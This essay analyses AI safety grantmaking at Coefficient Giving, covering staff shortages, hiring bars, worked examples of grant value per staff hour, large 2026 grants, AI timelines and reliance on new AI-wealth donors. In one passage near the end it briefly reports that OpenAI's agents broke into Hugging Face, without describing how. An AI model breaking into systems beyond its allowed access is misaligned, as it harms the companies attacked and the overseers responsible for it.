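Money that goes unspent because a post is empty can also be granted later. At the 5% return that Karnofsky assumed in 2023, $30 million would grow to $31.5 million in a year. Whether the delay does harm depends on how fast the opportunities get worse. If a dollar does 20% less good next year, the $31.5 million will do only as much good as $25.2 million would have done now, so the delay loses the equivalent of $4.8 million. If a dollar does just as much good next year, waiting is slightly better. Muehlhauser's argument is therefore much stronger for someone who expects transformative AI within a few years, as many of his colleagues did by then. It is also stronger if the staff shortage continues, because next year's grantmakers will be too busy to spend this year's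 leftover money.

### Why creating a project takes longer than funding one

Muehlhauser's team funded applications, renewed existing groups' grants, and increasingly created new projects, because it still had no good applications for much of the work it wanted to fund. He thought the field needed dozens of new projects, including a credible scorecard of AI companies' safety practices and more specialised outside auditors.

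Someone who applies for a grant has already chosen a problem, made a plan and decided to work on it. In active grantmaking, the funder's staff do much of this themselves, and they may spend months talking with a potential founder who then says no.

A funder may still have good reason to do this slower work. When staff time is scarce, the useful measure of a grant is the good it does beyond what the same money would do at the bar, per hour of staff time. In this invented example, the bar is 4 units of good per dollar.

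| Grant | Size | Good per dollar | Staff hours | Hours per $1 million | Good above the bar, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary application | $1 million | 5 | 40 | 40 | 25,000 |
| New organisation | $5 million | 12 | 400 | 80 | 100,000 |
| Renewal of a strong group | $10 million | 6 | 50 | 5 | 400,000 |

Creating the new organisation takes twice as many staff hours per dollar as the application, but does four times as much good per hour. The staff should do the renewal first, then create the new organisation, and leave the application for last. Muehlhauser's team made much the same choice when it closed its call for AI governance proposals to free staff for active grantmaking, and gave special attention to expanding its best existing grantees. He said he would rather have had enough staff to keep the call open too.

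Closing the call is right only if the new organisations turn out very well. If the organisation in the table produced 5 units per dollar instead of 12, it would produce 12,500 units above the bar per hour, half as much as the application.

Aaron Scher made this point in the discussion under Muehlhauser's post. He thought that Coefficient Giving had lots of money but few strong applicants, and that more grantmakers would help only if active grantmaking worked. He expected active grantmaking to be very hard and had seen no evidence that justified confidence in it. Another commenter, Buhl, had worked on starting new organisations and had found that starting one yourself was usually more effective than getting other people to start two. Buhl said it was hard to pass on a vision and to find anyone talented enough who wasn't already doing something as good.

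Muehlhauser had written that the team's results were strong, and that much of its success came from founders outside its existing network. He agreed that founders were also scarce, but thought staff could find more by spending longer searching. Without a list of the organisations his team had created, including those that failed, outsiders can't check whether he or Scher was right.

Scher's account of few applicants also seems to conflict with the hiring announcement, in which Coefficient Giving wrote that it had more promising opportunities than it could evaluate. Both can be true, because a team can have many decent proposals it hasn't read and none for the projects it considers most important.

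### Known groups that could take more money

Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, doubted that the money had to go unspent. He named five already well-known organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He offered the list as a quick proof of concept and hadn't examined the organisations closely. The five grants would total $50 million, more than Muehlhauser's lower estimate of what a new hire would move in a year.

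Muehlhauser wouldn't comment on particular groups, but he gave general reasons why a good group might lack money: Coefficient Giving might want it to have other donors, its additional work might fall below the bar, nobody might have had time to revisit a recent grant, or it might still be in the queue. He added that Alexander's information might be out of date if a group had just received a huge grant. Another commenter, Julia Wise, noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five groups, most of them within the past year.

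More grantmakers would therefore help some of these groups but not others. METR, which Habryka had described as mostly avoiding Open Philanthropy's money, probably wanted other donors.

A commenter called Larks suggested telling the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to each of its applicants. This would take little effort and be quite useful. Another funder could safely pay for a group that was waiting its turn, but it would want to know if Coefficient Giving had looked closely and found a problem.

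### Can part-time grantmakers do the work?

Alexander had sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund hires people who know the field to look into applicants for a month or two, and gives away millions of dollars on their advice. He argued that if such brief reviews work, Coefficient Giving should be able to use them too, and that if they don't, the fund may be doing harm and should stop.

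The blogger thezvi (2025) wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* about serving as a recommender three times. He put in well over the required hours in 2024 and 2025, but could not seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb.

He also reported that he struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, had plenty in 2024, and had even more good ones in 2025, many from groups whose needs had outgrown what the fund could give. Open Philanthropy's staff had described a similar shortage in 2021. His account is useful because he worked for a different funder and wasn't trying to fill jobs. It suggests that a lack of decent projects was no longer the main problem by 2024, though his standard may be lower than Coefficient Giving's.

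Muehlhauser replied to Alexander that he didn't know many of the fund's latest grantees. Many of the others were groups that Coefficient Giving had already funded and was happy to fund generously. He had information about some of them that made him less optimistic, and he wondered whether grantmakers with more time would have made the same choices. He also said that the fund made nearly all its grants in response to applications, whereas most of his own team's new staff time would probably go into strategy and active grantmaking.

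His reply weakens Alexander's dilemma. A brief review can work well for a group that a larger funder has already investigated. It would work less well for a new group with no record, and it can't find founders for organisations that don't exist yet. But Coefficient Giving renews many grants, and it could have used part-time reviewers for renewals while its own staff looked for founders. David T, another commenter, called outside reviewers the standard way for funders to remove this kind of bottleneck, though he thought independent ones might be hard to find in AI.

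Muehlhauser's reply also makes his estimate for new hires harder to interpret. New hires who spend most of their time on the slowest kind of grantmaking will reach $30 million in a year only if the organisations they help create receive very large first grants.

### Twenty-eight people for each grantmaker

Marcus Abramovitch tested the claim by estimating grantmakers' workload. He extrapolated from earlier estimates to guess that about 1,400 people worked full time on AI safety, and he assumed there were about 50 full-time grantmakers, or one for every 28 people. If an average organisation has 10 staff, that is fewer than three organisations per grantmaker. He argued that the true workload should be even lighter because many of the 1,400 work for AI companies or governments and don't need grants.

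A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who posts as "cb" replied that 1,400 was too low because it missed some staff at AI companies and some academics. cb thought it was better to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could work on AI safety if someone funded them, since drawing people into the field was one of the team's main aims. Renewals could also take time, because grantmakers gave advice, helped with important hires and encouraged groups to expand. For example, one colleague had worked closely with Heron AI Security on a list of pressing problems in information security.

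Abramovitch was not convinced. He wrote that if there were one grantmaker for every person in the field, everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do something else. He argued that cb's ratio would always seem to justify more hiring, because the number of people who could in principle join the field is almost unlimited. He also suggested that if money was plentiful but projects weren't, perhaps grantmakers should run projects.

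A count of people in the field raises a problem that neither of them discussed, though it does not show how long each grant takes. Dividing $1 billion by 1,400 people gives about $714,000 each, from one funder in one year. Some of the money would last several years, and some would pay for computing, which can cost more than salaries. Still, Coefficient Giving could spend at this rate only if existing groups had much larger budgets or many more people joined the field. On this point the count supports cb, because attracting people to the field takes longer than renewing grants to people already in it.

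### Over 1,500 applicants

Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient Giving had extended its deadline to May 24 because it had received too few applications. In late June, a rejected applicant posted the organisation's email in the discussion. According to the email, the round drew over 1,500 applications, or roughly 150 for each of 10 jobs. The applicant took this as proof that the bottleneck was imaginary.

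Others had already asked why the organisation left posts empty. Robi Rahman suggested making an offer to the runner-up. Muehlhauser replied that his team sometimes did, but it did not hire anyone below its bar for fit, partly because managers' time was scarce. An anonymous commenter thought this was a poor reason to leave millions of dollars idle and suspected that some people were vain about whom they worked with. Rahman later said that if managers were in short supply, Muehlhauser should hire more of them.

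The number of applicants doesn't show how many could do the job. But the funder chooses its hiring bar, and whether that bar is too high depends on how much good a slightly weaker candidate would do with the money. Suppose the funding bar is 4 units of good per dollar, and a strong grantmaker makes $30 million of grants a year that average 6 units per dollar. Those grants do 60 million units more good than the same money would do at the bar. A weaker candidate whose $30 million of grants averages 5 does 30 million units more. Hiring that person is worthwhile unless supervising them takes up at least half a year of a strong colleague's grantmaking. If the weaker candidate's grants average 3, the funder should leave the post empty, however many people applied.

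Coefficient Giving has published nothing that would let outsiders choose between these cases. Rose, who now led the field-building team, had said tentatively in 2023 that the organisation's hiring bar was somewhat too high. The stakes of each hire had grown a lot since then, which strengthened the case for taking more chances on candidates but also made a bad hire more damaging.

The discussion clarified that the shortage was worst among senior staff, as it had been in 2024, when the search for someone to lead technical grantmaking failed. Alexander had understood from Julian Hazell, who used to work on Muehlhauser's team, that grantmakers needed about six years' experience. Hazell and Muehlhauser both corrected this. Muehlhauser said that four of his colleagues had joined straight from university or around the time of graduate school, and that all of them had moved a lot of money within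 18 months. But his team could take on only so many junior people before it needed more experienced managers.

People outside Coefficient Giving tried to work around the shortage of grantmakers. In April 2026, *We're building grantmaking.ai* proposed a public database of AI safety projects seeking funding, with information to help donors judge them. To test it, the organisers planned to give away $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000, which would mean between 20 and 200 grants. The total was a thousandth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit that year. Small grants take the most staff time per dollar, so a large funder trying to spend quickly has the least reason to make them.

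### Bigger grants and fewer signatures

In September 2026, Oehlsen described the growth of Coefficient Giving's AI work. The organisation said it was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. August was exceptional. If the total for 2026 comes to exactly $1 billion, the other 11 months will average about $59 million, which is still about twice the monthly average for 2025.

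Most of the organisation's catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million date from 2026. Oehlsen gave these grants as examples of its new approach.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | A new organisation for rigorous alignment research, led by Geoffrey Irving |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million for two years | Expanding its technical research |
| Epoch AI | $68 million for three years | Roughly tripling its capacity, with new work on the economics of AI |
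| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10 million to start | Bringing leading mathematicians into AI safety |

The grant to Resolution is Coefficient Giving's largest ever for AI safety. It is more than the organisation committed to all technical safety research in 2024 and the first years of the program described earlier. Redwood's two large grants of 2021 and 2022 totalled about $20 million, and its new support is about three and a half times that. Epoch AI's renewal is more than double what it had received over the previous four years.

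Staff approved the $10 million for Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after first speaking to him. Open Philanthropy had once estimated that a typical investigation would take one to three months. Alexander's newsletter post *Open Thread 451* reported that the institute aimed to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and to reach 30 to 100 by September 2027.

Several changes made this speed possible. Staff shortened their investigations and dropped steps that caused delay, especially for grants that were clearly over the bar. A typical grant now needed active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Grantmakers also urged strong groups to ask for more money, including for computing and for salaries competitive with those at AI companies.

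Coefficient Giving opened a public call for founders, *Project Tailwind*. It offered up to $2 million to develop an idea, up to $20 million to build an organisation, and more in exceptional cases. Oehlsen thought many people working at leading AI companies could do more good by starting something of their own. A public call should save Muehlhauser's team some of the time it spent finding founders one by one, since interested people can come forward themselves.

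Despite these changes, Oehlsen still named staff time as the main limit and expected to keep refusing good proposals.

### How much of the limit was a choice?

The new hires can't have caused much of this growth. Applications for the spring hiring round closed on May 24, and Coefficient Giving was still choosing among candidates in June. Anyone hired in that round would have had little time to investigate grants that the organisation made in August.

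A funder's yearly commitments equal the number of grantmakers, times the number of grants each one makes, times the average size of a grant. Commitments for this portfolio were on course to grow at least 2.8-fold in 2026. If the number of grantmakers grew by half, the number of grants per grantmaker times the average grant size would have to nearly double. For staff growth alone to explain the increase, the number of grantmakers would have to almost triple.

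Larger grants clearly account for much of the expansion. The grants to Resolution, Redwood and Epoch AI add up to about $298 million. The average technical grant in 2025 was a little under $800,000, so committing as much at that size would take more than 370 grants. The three technical grantmakers averaged about 67 grants each that year, so one of them would have needed over five years to make that many. Each of the three large grants no doubt took longer than average to investigate, but surely less than 120 times as long.

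In 2024, when Open Philanthropy blamed a lack of staff for its low spending, a forum commenter pointed out that it could give away more money per hour of staff time. The organisation did so in 2026. It had set its own requirements for several signatures and lengthy investigations, and could have relaxed both earlier.

Still, faster approval was followed by more grants, which is some evidence that grantmakers' time had been scarce. If they had been waiting for good proposals, or for money from Good Ventures, shorter investigations would have given them more free time but no more grants.

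Grant size is harder to judge. Resolution was a new organisation, so nobody could have given it $160 million in 2024. Redwood may not have had plans worth $35 million a year then, and better AI models have since given researchers more to experiment on. But Oehlsen was proud that her grantmakers had encouraged grantees to propose bigger plans, and the grantmakers could have started doing this sooner. Groups probably asked for less money in earlier years partly because of what they thought Open Philanthropy would fund.

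Buhl had asked why Coefficient Giving didn't reduce its scrutiny instead of hiring. Hazell answered that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already investigating less rigorously than a year before. They therefore risk missing more mistakes. One commenter gave Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI as a reason for care, saying it looked terrible in hindsight. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when it was still a small nonprofit that emphasised safety. It will take years to learn whether the quick grants made in 2026 were as good as earlier, slower ones.

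### Shorter timelines

Oehlsen gave two reasons for the hurry that were unrelated to staffing. First, she and many experts had come to expect transformative AI sooner, potentially within the next few years. She cited fast progress in capabilities, AI systems that write software with little help, the revenue growth of AI companies, and her own daily use of AI. She remained uncertain, and thought most of the organisation's work was worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer.

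Shorter timelines reduce how much scrutiny is worthwhile. Suppose a funder is considering ten grants of $10 million each, and a two-month investigation of all ten would reveal that one is worthless, saving $10 million. If delay lowers the value of the work by 1% a month, the investigation costs the equivalent of about $2 million, so the funder should investigate. If delay lowers the value by 6% a month, because there is little time left for the research to matter, the investigation costs about $12 million and the funder should skip it.

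Open Philanthropy may therefore have been right to investigate slowly in 2022 and to stop doing so in 2026. Berger admitted that technical spending in 2024 was too slow, which suggests that the change came later than it should have, though he blamed hiring and pessimism about past grants rather than excessive scrutiny.

Timelines also affect how much Good Ventures wants to spend. In late 2025, Forbes India put Moskovitz's personal fortune at about $11 billion and the money already in the foundation at about $10 billion, with more in other charitable accounts. The couple gave over $600 million in the 2025 fiscal year, about 3% of that $21 billion. Their wealth could have paid for the 2026 expansion a year or two earlier. But shorter timelines weakened the case for saving, so Good Ventures could approve larger budgets without any change in staff.

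### Waiting for the new donors

Oehlsen's other reason was that much more philanthropic money might soon arrive from new donors. She thought a dollar today was worth more to growing groups than a dollar in two years, and that larger, stronger groups could use the new money well.

Most of this money would come from people who got rich from AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Berger expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. That figure covers all causes, not only AI safety, and it depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, noted in November that Anthropic had since gone public.

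Expecting new donors lowers a funder's bar for spending now. On the logarithmic curve Berger used in 2024, doubling a field's funding halves the good done by the next dollar. If others will soon pay for the best projects, Good Ventures' dollars will do less good later, so it should spend more of them before then. This could explain a large increase in grants even if Coefficient Giving had always had plenty of staff.

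New donors might also face a shortage of organisations to fund. Leicht wrote in *The Flood* that AI safety advocacy in Washington had only a handful of organisations, most of which thought alike about tactics. He feared that donors would either give these groups more than they could use well, and provoke a political backlash, or hold on to their money. More grantmakers would help only if they used their time to build a wider range of groups. Alexander, who in May had listed organisations that could take more money, wrote in September that billionaires had most of the obvious causes covered. He thought small donors were still needed for some partisan groups and political candidates, who can't accept certain kinds of institutional money.

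Stan's main objection was that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on what those companies were worth. Redwood's chief scientist, for instance, had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood's funder was counting on a wave of money from AI fortunes. Chen asked how likely leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted thought the chance was "not that low" and reported a 10% estimate from Claude, Anthropic's own model. Chen suspected that Moskovitz and other established funders were heavily exposed to AI as well. Another person he consulted thought this might matter less than it seemed, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled.

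Open Philanthropy had also expected new money in 2022, when it lowered its bar partly in anticipation of billions from FTX. It had better reasons to expect money this time because Anthropic sells a real product, and Good Ventures could pay for the 2026 grants by itself. The grantees face more risk than Open Philanthropy does, since Redwood's grant lasts two years and Epoch AI's three, and both are hiring to match their funding. If a crash keeps the new donors away, these groups will need Good Ventures to renew their grants at their new size, when its own fortune may also have shrunk.
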